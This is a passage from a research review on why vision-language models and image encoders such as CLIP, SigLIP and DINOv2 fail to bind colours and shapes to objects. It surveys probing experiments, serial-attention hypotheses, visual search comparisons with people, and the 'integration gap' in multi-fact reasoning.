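The comparison is uneven because it sets one vector against a whole grid of them. It still matters in practice, since contrastive training typically uses a single vector per image while many VLMs receive the patch tokens. The 92.2% also comes from easy scenes. ColorShape objects never overlap, so a patch inside a red square already has the right colour and only needs information about the outline from its neighbours. The probe then has to read from the right location.

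### Occlusion and resolution

To make binding harder, Huang and colleagues rendered three-dimensional scenes with four colours and three shapes and lowered the camera in steps, so that nearer objects covered more of those behind. The share of binding information beyond the features fell at every step, from 58.7% at the highest camera position to 45.0% at the lowest.

The probe in this test received the summary token together with the average of the patch tokens, so the result doesn't show whether the separate patch tokens would be affected as much. Some of the loss must also come from the images themselves. In one of the low views, a red cube hides almost all of a grey one, so the image gives an encoder little information about the grey cube.

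Higher image resolution helped on ColorShape but made little difference on the rendered scenes. In a version of ColorShape with seven colours and seven shapes, a CLIP encoder that takes 336 by 336 pixel images resolved 56.4% of the uncertainty about pairings, compared with 47.7% for one that takes 224 by 224. On the rendered scenes, the figures were 68.5% and 68.1%.

### Why one vector loses the pairing

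In a separate experiment, Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026) kept one encoder frozen and changed only how they read its output. Their paper, *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*, used SigLIP, a Google model trained on images and captions in much the same way as CLIP. Each synthetic image showed one small target among 10 to 50 other objects. The target was a circle or an upright triangle in red, yellow or purple, and the probe had to classify it as one of the six combinations. Some of the other objects had the target's colour and some had its shape, but none had both.

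For each test image, the researchers made altered versions in which the target swapped colour, shape or both with another object. Each altered version had the same number of each colour and shape as the original, so a readout that only counts features gives the same answer for both and gets at least one wrong. The researchers gave credit only when both answers were right, which happens 2.8% of the time by guessing.

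When the target appeared alone, every readout named it correctly at least 99.6% of the time. When it appeared among other objects, a probe on SigLIP's summary vector scored 3.2%, and one on the plain average of the patch tokens scored 3.5%. The "foveated" readout, which uses a single learned attention query to take a weighted average of the patch tokens, scored 93.5% without being given the targets' positions. An oracle that averaged only the patches at the target's known position scored 99.3%.

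The arithmetic of averaging explains the gap. Suppose an edit to the target changes M of the N patch tokens, by Δx on average, and leaves the others almost untouched. The average over all tokens then changes by

Δz ≈ (M/N) Δx

SigLIP cuts these images into 729 patches, and the target was about as large as one patch, so it touched four at most. Editing the target therefore moved the average by about half a percent of the change in the affected tokens. Changing the irrelevant objects moved the average too. Michalkiewicz and colleagues found that changing these objects caused 7 to 15 times as much variation as changing the target in the plain average, but only about 0.3 times as much in the foveated readout.

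This account resembles the interference view in that the pairing is obscured when a network combines many objects, but it differs on where this happens. In this experiment, the patch tokens kept the objects apart well enough, and pooling mixed them.

The result is weaker on photographs. Michalkiewicz and colleagues took pairs of questions about two objects of the same kind in one image, such as the colours of the upper and the lower animal, and again required both answers to be right. A probe given only the questions scored 2.3%, the two readouts that pool the whole image scored 3.8% and 4.3%, and a foveated readout whose query came from the question scored 17.0%. Even the oracle, which was given the location of each object, reached only 33.0%. They attribute this mostly to noisy labels and to objects of several colours, which is plausible, but it is still unclear how much colour information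 the tokens hold in photographs. The foveated readout also had an advantage in the synthetic task because its six targets were always the same, so it could learn a single fixed query for them.

### Which patches belong together

Grouping should help with feature assignment, because a network that can tell which patches form one object can collect that object's features without taking in its neighbour's. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested for it with a probe called IsSameObject. It takes the vectors x and y of two patches and estimates the probability that the patches belong to the same object. The most accurate version computes

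σ(xᵀW₁ᵀW₂y + b)

where σ turns a score into a probability, b is a constant, and W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices that project each patch into a much smaller space. Apart from σ and b, this has the same form as the product of a query and a key in attention, so a later attention layer could in principle compute the same thing.

The probe learned to tell whether two image patches belong to the same object, using photographs in which people had outlined the objects. Most pairs of patches come from different objects, so always answering "different" is right 72.6% of the time. On DINOv2-Large the probe reached 90.2%, making about 64% fewer errors. It performed best on features from about three quarters of the way through the network. A probe that first assigned each patch to a class, such as car or chair, and then compared the classes did worse, so the signal contains more than object class.

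Training mattered more than architecture. A vision transformer trained on labelled photographs reached 84.2% and CLIP 82.9%, but MAE, which learns by filling in hidden patches of an image, reached only 76.3%. All three are vision transformers, so if the architecture alone produced grouping, MAE should have it too.

Li and colleagues also tested the probe on a picture with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. In the middle layers of DINOv2 the probe separated the cars, but in later layers it increasingly treated all the red cars as one object. This could matter for VLMs, which usually take their image tokens from one of the encoder's last layers.

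To test whether the network uses this signal, the researchers used the probe to isolate the part of each patch vector that carries it, shuffled that part among the patches of an image, and retrained the components that label and outline objects. Complete shuffling reduced accuracy in labelling regions by class, measured by the overlap between predicted and true regions, from 44.1% to 39.2%. Accuracy in outlining individual objects fell from 35.1% to 28.2%, and DINOv2's training loss rose from 0.618 to 0.675. When the researchers instead gave all patches of an object their average signal, using the true outlines to group the patches, accuracy in outlining individual objects rose from 35.1% to 37.0%.

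This is better evidence than decoding alone, because changing the signal changed what the network could do. But it assumes the probe separated grouping from everything else in the vector, which Li and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. If the shuffled part also carried some colour or texture information, the damage overstates the role of grouping. They also say they have not shown a causal link between grouping and performance on later tasks, and they tested only the division of images into regions, not visual reasoning.

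### How far the grouping signal reaches

Two patches picked at random from the same object usually lie close together, so a probe can score well by linking neighbours. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, a paper by a single independent researcher, examined how IsSameObject depends on distance. For pairs from the same object, the probability that the probe recognises them as such falls with their distance d, measured in patches, roughly as

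P = a·exp(−d/λ) + c

The first term decays with distance at a rate set by λ, and c is a floor that remains at any distance. For DINOv3, the successor of DINOv2, λ was about 5.5 and c about 0.43 on a large set of everyday photographs, so the first term halves every 3.8 patches. The measured probability fell from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 for those more than 15 patches apart, which means the probe missed more than half of the distant pairs. CLIP gave similar values (λ about 7.6, c about 0.42). In MAE the signal was too close to chance to show any pattern.

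The probe does worst on large objects. In another set of photographs, it recognised 97.5% of same-object pairs in objects covering two to four patches, but 61.6% in objects covering 64 or more. At equal distances between patches, it does almost equally well on small and large objects, so the weakness seems to come from distance rather than size itself.

The probe was also 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes, and the gap hardly changed when Singal compared only pairs at similar distances or objects of similar size. Part of the gap arises because objects of the same class look alike, but a simple measure of similarity between patch vectors showed a gap of only 5 to 6 points. Singal connects the probe's confusion to the floor c and suggests that what remains at long range reflects an object's class more than its identity.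 The evidence for this link is thin, because it is a correlation over four layers in each of two models.

Occlusion had no effect on grouping once Singal compared objects of equal size, with differences of about one point or less. This does not contradict the finding of Huang and colleagues. Grouping means identifying which visible patches belong to the same object, and the patches of a half-hidden cube can be grouped correctly even if too little of it is visible to tell that it is a cube.

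Singal's measurements reproduce the finding that grouping emerges in training, but they change the interpretation of the 90.2%. The signal is mostly local, strong enough to group the parts of a mug but much weaker for a bus that fills the frame. The size of the decline with distance depends on the probe. In DINOv3, the drop from near to far pairs was 0.19 with one type of probe and 0.44 with another, so only the existence of a decline is well established. Singal does not identify its cause.

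### CLIP as a "bag of words"

CLIP can also lose the pairing when it compares its image vector with a caption's vector. Early tests looked only at the result of that comparison. In *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (2022), Lewis, Nayak and colleagues tested CLIP on scenes with two objects, including combinations that were new to it, and it did poorly. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) popularised the term "bag of words" for such models, meaning that they treat a caption as an unordered collection of words.

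Yuksekgonul and colleagues built ARO, a benchmark of more than 50,000 test cases. In its attribute test, a model sees a photograph and chooses between two captions, such as one with a crouched cat and an open door and one with an open cat and a crouched door. CLIP chose correctly in 62% of cases, where guessing gives 50%. Other models from the same period did much better, including BLIP with 88% and X-VLM with 87%, so not all vision-language models shared this failure.

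The same researchers also explained why ordinary tests had missed the problem. When they shuffled the words in the captions of two standard data sets, most models matched images and captions almost as accurately as before. This fits the argument that contrastive training gives a model little reason to learn pairings.

### Pairings survive in each encoder separately

A failure to match images and captions could come from the image vector, the text vector or the comparison between them. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, tested each separately. They first confirmed the earlier finding that CLIP often fails to tell the right caption from one with the attributes swapped. It chose correctly 50% to 56% of the time on three sets of computer-generated scenes.

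They then trained linear probes on the image vectors alone and on the text vectors alone. Each probe predicted one attribute, such as the colour of the cube in a scene with a cube and another object. On rendered scenes of simple solids, the probes were 96% accurate with image vectors and 100% with text vectors. On scenes of coloured animals, they were 95% and 100% accurate.

The researchers' chance level of 12%, based on eight possible colours, is too low a baseline for these results. A probe that detects which two colours are in a scene, but not which one belongs to the cube, will be right about half the time. Their own control is a better baseline. They trained versions of the encoders to recognise attributes without linking them to objects, and probes on these versions reached 66% for images and 85% for text. CLIP's image vectors clearly do better than that, but the margin is smaller for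 text.

As objects were added, accuracy on images fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% with many, but accuracy on text stayed above 80%. Koishigarina and colleagues also adapted the conjunction search of Campbell and colleagues, testing whether a red sphere could be detected among green spheres and red cubes. A linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors was correct more than 80% of the time, with up to 35 objects. CLIP's own comparison with captions stayed at chance on the same images, as did a classifier on a network with random weights.

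If the image and text vectors both contain the pairings of attributes with objects, a small adjustment might align them. CLIP scores an image and a caption by the product of their vectors, f(image)·g(text). Koishigarina and colleagues inserted a matrix A, making the score f(image)·A g(text), and trained only A, using captions with swapped attributes as wrong answers. Accuracy on new scenes rose from 58% to 95% for the solids and from 50% to 94% for the animals. Since A adds no information to either vector, both must already have contained the pairings.

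The same method helped less on photographs. Accuracy on the attribute part of ARO rose from 63% to 69%, close to the 71% of a version of CLIP that other researchers had fully retrained on swapped captions. The matrix also made CLIP slightly worse at classifying single objects. Misalignment may therefore explain nearly all of the failure in simple scenes but less of it in photographs.

CLIP's errors in use look like the ones this account predicts. *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering* (2026) reports that ordinary CLIP search often returns scenes with the right attributes on the wrong objects, and that 42.2% of these errors involved colour. *BindCLIP* (2026) attributes the problem to alignment, and links the words of a caption to patches of the image instead of only comparing one vector for the caption with one for the image. With CLIP's own weights frozen,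 it outperformed plain CLIP on ARO and two similar benchmarks, with the largest gains on questions about relations between objects.

### Why the two encoders disagree

*How can embedding models bind concepts?*, by Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, asks why the image and text vectors fail to line up if both contain the pairings. It defines a binding function as the rule that turns a list of objects into a vector. CLIP has two of them, one for images and one for captions:

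B_img(s) = f(x_s) and B_txt(s) = g(y_s)

Here s is a scene, x_s is its image and y_s is its caption. To match images with captions, the two functions have to give compatible vectors for the same scene, even when it contains unfamiliar objects.

The vector for a scene is roughly a sum of vectors for its objects, so the researchers could remove parts of it to find out what the probes depend on. For each scene, they subtracted the part of the image vector that the individual features explain. The probes' accuracy on features fell from 94% to 5%, but they still recognised 85% of the objects, compared with 96% before. Subtracting the object vectors left the probes unable to detect either features or objects. So CLIP stores something about each object beyond its separate features.

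Binding information makes up a small part of CLIP's image and text vectors. In scenes of coloured animals, sums of feature vectors accounted for 71% of the variation between image vectors, and sums of object vectors accounted for 84%. For text vectors, the figures were 84% and 92%. CLIP's similarity score uses the whole vector, so information about individual features may outweigh information about how they are paired.

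The researchers then tested whether CLIP follows a general rule when it combines features. They trained small networks to predict CLIP's vector for a scene from a list of its colours and shapes, and tested them on scenes made entirely of objects left out of training. The predicted vectors usually contained the right features, with accuracy above 80% once training covered more than 30% of the possible objects. But the predicted image vectors contained the right objects less than 20% of the time, however large the network. The researchers conclude that CLIP handles each combination in its own way, close to memorising it. If the image and text encoders do this independently, they have no common rule that would make them agree on a new combination.

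The unfamiliar scenes from which probes read colours correctly could contain only new pairs of familiar objects, because a probe for the colour of a cube can't answer "red" unless it has seen red cubes in training. The networks that failed had to predict objects they had never seen, so the two results need not conflict.

Models that produce one vector can be trained to avoid this limitation. The researchers trained pairs of small transformers from scratch on artificial scenes with up to two objects and tested them on objects absent from training. With 400 possible objects, the models needed to see about half of them before they recognised new ones reliably. With 125,000, their accuracy jumped from below chance to nearly perfect as the share of objects seen in training rose from 30% to 40%.

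In the models that succeeded, the combining rule was well described by multiplication. A sum can't separate the two scenes with swapped colours, but a product can. Write r, b, s and c for the vectors of red, blue, square and circle, and ⊙ for multiplying two vectors entry by entry. If a network represents each object by the product of its features and adds up the objects, the difference between the two scenes is

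(r ⊙ s + b ⊙ c) − (b ⊙ s + r ⊙ c) = (r − b) ⊙ (s − c)

This is zero only if, in every entry, either the two colours or the two shapes have the same value. Like a compositional code, the rule also extends to combinations the network has never seen. When fitted to CLIP, the same formula recovered the features but almost none of the objects.

Unlike CLIP, these small models were trained directly on whole objects, with wrong answers that had swapped features, so a list of features was not enough to succeed. The experiment shows that a single vector can bind features in a way that generalises, but not that CLIP would learn to do so from more internet captions.

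### What a probe can and cannot show

Successful decoding shows that a vector contains some information, but how much it shows depends partly on how powerful the probe is. Huang and colleagues prove that processing an image can never add binding information, so the pixels always contain at least as much as any later layer. A sufficiently powerful probe could do the visual processing itself and decode the pairings from the raw image, so its success would show very little. Small probes are more informative than large ones because what matters for a model is how easily a later stage can extract the pairings.

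Even a small probe's accuracy can overstate what a model has learned. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, a linear probe recognised objects 71% of the time from the image vectors of an untrained network with random weights, compared with 96% for CLIP. The untrained network's vectors still keep much of the information in the image, and the probe itself learns to use it. The difference between the two figures therefore shows what training contributes.

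The more serious problem is that a model may not use information that a probe can decode, as Savietto and colleagues found for colour. Huang and colleagues likewise warn that the information they measure may be inaccessible to the model's own mechanisms. Editing a vector is a stronger test than decoding it, but only if researchers then observe how the model behaves. Uselis and colleagues replaced one object with another in CLIP's scene vectors, but they evaluated the result with probes and by finding the nearest vectors of other scenes. Neither method shows which caption CLIP would choose given the edited vector.

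CLIP can fail to use binding information that its image vectors contain. A linear probe finds the colour of the cube in 96% of these vectors, but CLIP's own score picks the right caption only slightly more often than the 50% expected by chance. A VLM could similarly fail to use the binding information in its patch tokens. The probe that recovered 92.2% of that information was trained on 39,200 images with every object labelled, whereas a language model has to learn to look up the right patches from whatever images and questions are in its training data.

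## The view that models lack step-by-step visual attention

A VLM might hold the right colours and shapes in its patch tokens and still answer wrongly because it never examines the objects one at a time. People examine objects one by one when a scene is too crowded to take in at a glance, and in Treisman and Gelade's theory this is how features get joined into objects. Budny, Ghods and colleagues (2025), in *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning*, propose that VLMs largely lack this ability and that this explains a wide range of their failures, including in counting and geometry.

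VLMs write their answers one word at a time, and each word can depend on the earlier ones, so in one sense they do work in steps. Budny and colleagues accept this but argue that the steps take place in language, not over the image. A model can work through a list of objects if it can refer to each one, such as "the red shape". It has much more trouble if the objects are hard to tell apart in words, or if the task is to mentally rotate a shape.

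The proposal is compatible with the interference view, and several researchers, including Campbell, Webb and Cohen, worked on both. It adds the prediction that models will fail tasks that take people longer.

### Three tasks that take people time

Budny and colleagues used human reaction time to measure how much serial processing a task requires. They gave three kinds of task to people recruited online and to four VLMs: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen2.5 VL.

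The first task was to find the odd one out among six geometric figures. Five followed the same rule, for instance that two lines are parallel. The sixth had the same parts but lacked two of the relations between them. The task had 37 rules with 100 trials each, and each figure took one to four geometric elements to construct. On more complex rules, people took longer and the models made more mistakes. Across rules, people's reaction time and the models' accuracy correlated at r = −0.73.

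In the second task, people and models counted between one and eight irregular shapes. The shapes were either separate or overlapped by 60% to 80%, and were either all one colour or all different colours, with 800 images for each of the four combinations. Models did worse with more objects and much worse when the objects overlapped. Different colours raised the models' accuracy on overlapping shapes from 43.9% to 61.7%, but people's only from 69.9% to 71.8%. Budny and colleagues infer that colour gave the models a way to refer to each object in words. Another possibility is that different colours make the borders between overlapping shapes easier for the vision encoder to detect, which would help with grouping before any language processing.

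The third task, mental rotation, was to say whether two letter-like shapes shown at different angles were the same or mirror images. People take longer the further they have to turn one shape to match the other, which psychologists interpret as a sign that they rotate it gradually in their minds. The models' accuracy fell as the angle grew, and for rotations of up to 90 degrees it correlated with people's reaction time at r = −0.88. On a sample of trials between 90 and 270 degrees, the models were right 47.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

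None of the three tasks requires a model to say which colour belongs to which shape. Counting overlapping shapes mainly tests grouping, and mental rotation involves only two objects. If the hypothesis is right, it should also apply to feature assignment, but these experiments don't test that directly.

### Giving the models more steps

Correlations can't show that the models lack serial processing, so Budny and colleagues also tried to supply it. They asked the same four models to reason in words before answering. They also tested three models trained to reason at length (OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4) and gave o3 tools to crop or rotate images. The table shows how accurately people and models counted across all images with one to eight objects.

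| | Apart, one colour | Apart, different colours | Overlapping, one colour | Overlapping, different colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.7% | 98.5% | 69.9% | 71.8% |
| Four models, direct answer | 85.0% | 91.3% | 43.9% | 61.7% |
| Same models, reasoning in words | 89.2% | 96.0% | 41.3% | 61.1% |
| Three models trained to reason | 95.6% | 99.7% | 43.9% | 72.1% |

The models trained to reason scored 99.7% when the objects were spaced apart and had different colours, the condition in which a model can most easily list the objects in words. When the shapes overlapped and shared one colour, these models did no better than the others.

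The results for overlapping shapes of different colours are less clear. Budny and colleagues report no significant gain from reasoning training when objects overlapped, but their averages show a gain of about 10 points over direct answers, enough to match people. Such a gain would fit the hypothesis quite well, because these shapes can also be named by colour. Reasoning also helped with separate shapes of one colour, which a model can't name by colour but could name by position.

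The tool test used a smaller and harder set of trials, with 50 images of eight objects for each counting condition.

| Eight objects | Apart, one colour | Apart, different colours | Overlapping, one colour | Overlapping, different colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.9% | 93.8% | 73.5% | 73.9% |
| Four models, direct answer | 58.5% | 75.0% | 9.5% | 14.5% |
| Three models trained to reason | 79.2% | 99.3% | 8.7% | 29.3% |
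| o3 with image tools | 100% | 100% | 10.0% | 28.0% |

With tools, o3 counted every set of separate objects correctly but was right on only 10% of images with overlapping shapes of one colour. Tools also raised accuracy on the hard rotation trials to 88.8%, compared with 48.4% for the models trained to reason and 75.2% for people.

Budny and colleagues call these results causal evidence for the hypothesis, but the models trained to reason differ from the other four in many ways besides reasoning. The tool results also come from o3 alone, while the row above them averages three models. Only the test of asking models to reason in words used the same models throughout. Asking improved counting by 4 to 5 points when objects lay apart, but did not help with overlapping objects or rotation.

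The tools also do more than direct a model's attention. A program that rotates a letter does the hard part of a mental rotation task, so a model's success with it is weak evidence of whether the model lacked attention or the ability to transform a shape. Cropping is closer to what people do when they attend to one object, so its success with separate objects is better evidence that models lack step-by-step attention.

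The failure on overlapping shapes has two possible explanations. Budny and colleagues argue that cropping can't isolate an object when another lies across it, so the model needs a form of serial attention that works inside the image. Alternatively, the model may be unable to detect where one shape ends and the next begins, in which case serial attention would not help because the model could not select a single shape to attend to. Singal's finding that patch tokens carry only a weak grouping signal over long distances makes this second explanation plausible, though nobody has tested it on these images.

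### Splitting one image into three

Campbell and colleagues had already tried a different way of reducing the load on a model, in an experiment on visual analogies. Their experiment is the most direct evidence that trouble with features and trouble with reasoning occur together, because they measured both on the same pictures.

Each of the 200 problems had three pairs of coloured shapes. The two objects in the source pair were related in a certain way, for example by having the same shape but different colours. The model had to choose between two target pairs, one with exactly the same relations and one that matched on only one relation. In the unified condition all three pairs appeared in one image. In the decomposed condition each pair had its own image, and the model received the three images in sequence.

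Campbell and colleagues also asked the models to list the colour and shape of every object, to name one feature of one object, and to say whether the two objects in a pair shared a colour or a shape. The table gives the accuracy with one image, then with three.

| Model | Analogy | Listing all features | One feature | One relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4v | 91% → 99% | 85% → 100% | 95% → 98% | 80% → 91% |
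| GPT-4o | 99% → 100% | 97% → 100% | 86% → 94% | 88% → 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 92% → 99% |
| Gemini Ultra 1.5 | 56% → 60% | 100% → 100% | 81% → 83% | 84% → 89% |

Splitting the image helped wherever there was room for improvement. For the analogy itself, almost all the evidence comes from GPT-4v, whose errors fell from about 18 in 200 problems to about 2, because GPT-4o and Claude were already at or near the maximum.

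GPT-4v's scores are about what one would expect if misread features caused its wrong analogies. Suppose it solved every problem whose features it could list correctly and guessed on the rest. With one image, it would score 85% plus half of the other 15%, or 92.5%, and it actually scored 91%. With three images, it would score 100%, and it scored 99%. The same rule predicts 98.5% and 100% for GPT-4o, which scored 99% and 100%.

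Gemini Ultra 1.5 does not fit this view. It listed every feature correctly in both conditions, so it should have solved every analogy, but it scored 56% and 60%. Guessing would score 50%, and the small gain from splitting the image is well within the margin of error. Some other weakness must have limited the model, perhaps in comparing the relations after identifying them.

Gemini was also less accurate at naming a single feature (81%) than at listing all of them (100%), as was GPT-4o with one image (86% against 97%). A model that can describe all six objects but gives the wrong colour for "the left object in target pair 1" has probably picked the wrong object, which looks like a failure to link words to objects.

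The analogy also requires less binding than it seems to. To tell whether the two objects in a pair have the same colour, a model only has to know how many colours the pair contains, not which colour belongs to which shape. A model that swapped the colours within every pair would still solve every problem, but one that mixed up features from different pairs would not. Presenting the pairs in three separate images prevents the second kind of error. The model also doesn't have to find "the pair on the bottom left", and it may get more image tokens for each object. So the gain from separate images is good evidence that putting several pairs in one image causes errors, but not that binding is the only reason.

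### Following a trail through an image

When experimenters split an image, they do part of the looking for the model. Berman and Deng (2025), in *VLMs have Tunnel Vision*, tested whether models could do all the looking themselves. Their "visual scavenger hunt" shows a grid of coloured shapes, each with a label that names another shape in the grid. Starting from a given shape, such as the blue square, the model has to follow the labels for two, three or four steps and name the colour of the final shape. With 11 colours, guessing is right about 9% of the time. A human tester made no mistakes.

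Of the models Berman and Deng tested in spring 2025, only o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro did clearly better than guessing. Difficulty reading the labels doesn't explain the failures, because the three models they checked for this, including o4-mini, read the label in the top left corner correctly in all 20 test images. Weaker models often found the first shape and then made up the rest of the route.

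The errors of the stronger models look more like binding errors. In the answers that Berman and Deng read closely, Gemini's mistakes all happened partway through, when it confused the right shape with a nearby one that had a similar colour, label or shape. When o4-mini tried to write out the whole grid, it got every label right but attached some of them to shapes and colours that weren't there. These models could carry out a sequence of steps but made mistakes within individual steps.

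Small error rates compound quickly in such a task. If a model takes each step correctly with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it completes k steps with probability pᵏ. At 90% per step, that gives 81% for two steps and 66% for four. A model with no weakness in sequencing can therefore do badly on long chains because it sometimes attends to the wrong object. After a wrong step, the next label names a shape that isn't in the grid about 30% of the time. People would catch many wrong steps this way, but Berman and Deng saw no model use a missing shape as a sign that it had gone wrong.

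In another of their tests, models had to follow a wire from a port on a circuit board to the component at its other end. When all the wires had the same colour, the best model was right 27% of the time, about twice the rate of guessing. Nearly every model did better when each wire had its own colour, which makes it possible to match the two ends without following the wire. The models had also done best in the counting experiment when they could use colour as a shortcut.

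### What reaction time measures

Budny and colleagues' main evidence depends on human reaction time measuring serial processing. But people also take longer when a task is hard for other reasons. For example, they recognise a single object more slowly in a blurred photograph than in a clear one, although there is nothing to search through.

In *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023) showed people 4,771 photographs for between 17 milliseconds and 10 seconds and asked them to choose the object's name from a list of 50. Each photograph was cropped around a single object, and only the longest exposure gave people time to move their eyes. The researchers measured a photograph's difficulty by the shortest exposure at which most people recognised the object. Image classifiers were much less accurate on the photographs that people needed longer to recognise.

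So human time predicts where models fail even when the task doesn't involve examining several objects. The measures differ slightly, since Mayo and colleagues limited viewing time and Budny and colleagues recorded response time. More viewing time might still allow a series of steps inside the brain. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) lists three possible reasons extra time helps people: they gather more evidence from a noisy image, signals pass back and forth between areas of the brain, or they move their eyes across the object. Only the last clearly involves looking at one part after another.

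Budny and colleagues' data suggest the same conclusion. In the geometric task, the models' accuracy correlated about as strongly with people's accuracy (r = 0.75) as with people's reaction time (r = −0.73). Both correlations would follow if some rules are harder than others for anyone.

One way to separate the two explanations is to ask how well time predicts the models' accuracy among rules that people find equally hard. Write T for people's time, A for their accuracy and M for the models' accuracy. The correlation of T with M after removing the influence of A is

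(r_TM − r_TA · r_AM) / √[(1 − r_TA²)(1 − r_AM²)]

The answer depends on r_TA, the correlation between people's time and accuracy. If r_TA were −0.5, the remaining correlation would be −0.62, and time would still predict a good deal. If it were −0.8, the remaining correlation would be −0.33, and time would explain only about a tenth of the differences that accuracy left unexplained.

Under the hypothesis, the gap between people and models should also grow on harder tasks, because people keep their accuracy by taking more time. The gap did grow in counting. With overlapping shapes of one colour, people led by 26 points across all images and by 64 points on images with eight objects. In the geometric task, the gap barely changed, from 11 points on all rules to 12.5 on a harder selection. People got only 58% of that selection right, so taking more time had not kept their accuracy high.

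### People and models on the same search displays

For binding, visual search is a better test of the hypothesis, because conjunction search requires knowing which colour goes with which shape. Budny and colleagues left visual search for future work. *Human-Like Attention?* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2026) has since compared 1,250 people with three small Google models on identical images. The target was always a plain yellow square (or a cube, in three-dimensional scenes) among 3 to 256 other objects. The models had to answer immediately, without reasoning.

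Across the 18 combinations of search condition and scene type, the models' error rates rose with people's reaction times (rank correlation ρ = 0.91) and error rates (ρ = 0.82). Zhang and colleagues attribute much of this to the images, since objects that resemble each other make a search harder for any system. They also point out that rising search times do not prove that people search serially. A process that handles all the objects at once, but with a fixed total capacity, would slow down too.

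The results for individual conditions are more informative than the overall correlation. People took longer to find a yellow square among yellow circles as the number of circles grew, yet the models remained highly accurate in flat scenes. The models did badly when looking for a plain yellow square among textured yellow squares, a search that required no combination of features, and missed about half of the targets in the largest displays. Neither result would be expected if the models failed only where people have to bind features one object at a time.

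An experiment by Zhang and colleagues supports the hypothesis more specifically. They compared a display of yellow circles and blue squares with one that also contained blue circles but had the same total number of objects, and therefore fewer yellow ones. People found the second display easier, probably because they ignored everything blue and checked only the yellow objects, but it was harder for the models. General difficulty can't easily explain these opposite effects. The models, which had to answer in one go, apparently didn't use the two-step process of looking for a colour and then checking shapes within it.

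A model that can reason at length might attend to an image step by step. In *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, Wick (2026) used the number of tokens (words and word fragments) a model writes while reasoning as a counterpart to reaction time. GPT-5.5 wrote about 5 more tokens for each letter added to a conjunction search when the target was present, and no more than half a token more per letter when the target had a unique colour. People's reaction times show the same pattern.

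Searching for a T among Ls of the same colour is slow and apparently serial for people. When there was no T, GPT-5.5's reasoning grew from about 80 tokens with 4 letters to 422 with 32. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote three or four tokens however many letters there were, and made no mistakes. Either it solved the task without a series of steps, or the steps took place inside the network and didn't add to the token count. In both cases, the model didn't need to reason in words to do a task that people do slowly.

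Reasoning did matter in another of Wick's tests, in which the models had to say whether a display of vertical bars contained a tilted one. When there was no tilted bar, GPT-5.5 was right on all 100 trials and typically wrote 241 tokens. Claude again hardly reasoned, and was right on 51 of 100. Claude's result is what the serial-deficit hypothesis would predict for a model that answers at a glance, but people find this task easy. Wick's effort measure also depends on how each model was trained to use its reasoning, so the comparison between the two models is loose.

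### What a joint failure says about its cause

Poor binding could cause bad reasoning by giving a model wrong facts to reason from. A lack of step-by-step attention could instead cause both failures, as could a general weakness, such as low image resolution, that makes a model worse at all visual tasks. In all three cases, a model would fail at both binding and reasoning.

Researchers who study brain injuries have long faced this kind of problem. Davies explains in *Double Dissociation* (2010) that a patient who loses two abilities at once may have damage to something both depend on, or to separate parts of the brain that lie close together. Losing only one ability is not decisive either, since that ability may simply be harder. Researchers therefore look for a double dissociation, in which one patient has lost only the first ability and another has lost only the second.

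In the classic example, a patient known as HM could repeat a short list of digits but could not form new lasting memories, while another, KF, could form lasting memories but could barely repeat two digits. Before KF, the dominant theory held that information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory, and the case persuaded many researchers that there was another route. Davies stresses that even this was an inference to the best explanation, not a proof.

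Gemini Ultra 1.5 shows half of such a pattern, because it read the features perfectly but failed at the analogies. That alone could just mean that analogies are harder. The other half would be a model that misreads features but solves the analogies. This is possible because swapping colours within a pair does no harm in this task, but none of the four models clearly did it. GPT-4v came closest, with 85% on features and 91% on analogies, and guessing accounts for the difference.

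An experiment could also change one ability and measure both binding and reasoning. Splitting the images raised both of GPT-4v's scores, but it changed too many things at once to show which of them mattered. A cleaner test would leave the images alone and teach a model to attend to objects in turn, for instance by pointing to each one. If serial attention is the shared cause, binding and reasoning should both improve, including on tasks where the model can't name the objects in words. If reasoning fails only because the model gets the objects' features wrong, a model given the correct features as text should reason well without that training.

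## The view that combining correct facts is a separate weakness

A model that receives the correct features of every object as text can still reason badly. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) tested eight open VLMs on puzzles that require several facts at once. The models read almost every fact correctly when asked about it alone, yet their answers to the larger puzzles usually broke at least one rule. Dai, Wang and Xie, who wrote the paper, call this difference the integration gap. On this view, a model with perfect binding would still fail at many multi-step tasks. Gemini Ultra 1.5 is an earlier example. It listed every feature in the visual analogies correctly but scored close to chance on the analogies themselves.

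### What compounding would predict

The simplest explanation for failure on long tasks is that small reading errors compound, as mistakes within single steps can in Berman and Deng's scavenger hunt. If errors are independent, a model that reads 95% of facts correctly would answer about 60% (0.95¹⁰) of ten-fact questions correctly. To answer 90% correctly, it would need to read about 99% of facts correctly.

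If wrong answers came only from compounded reading errors, a model that read every fact correctly would always give the right answer. One can test this explanation by measuring how often a model's final answer is right when it has read every fact correctly.

### Choosing three cards out of eight

Dai and colleagues' main task shows a grid of two, four, six or eight cards. Each card describes an item by its cost, weight, value, colour and type, and lists the other items it is compatible with. The model has to choose three items (or both, if there are only two). Their total cost and weight must stay within limits, at least one must have a given colour, no more than a set number may be of a given type, and all must be compatible. A program generated 1,600 of these puzzles, 400 for each grid size, and kept only puzzles with exactly one valid selection.

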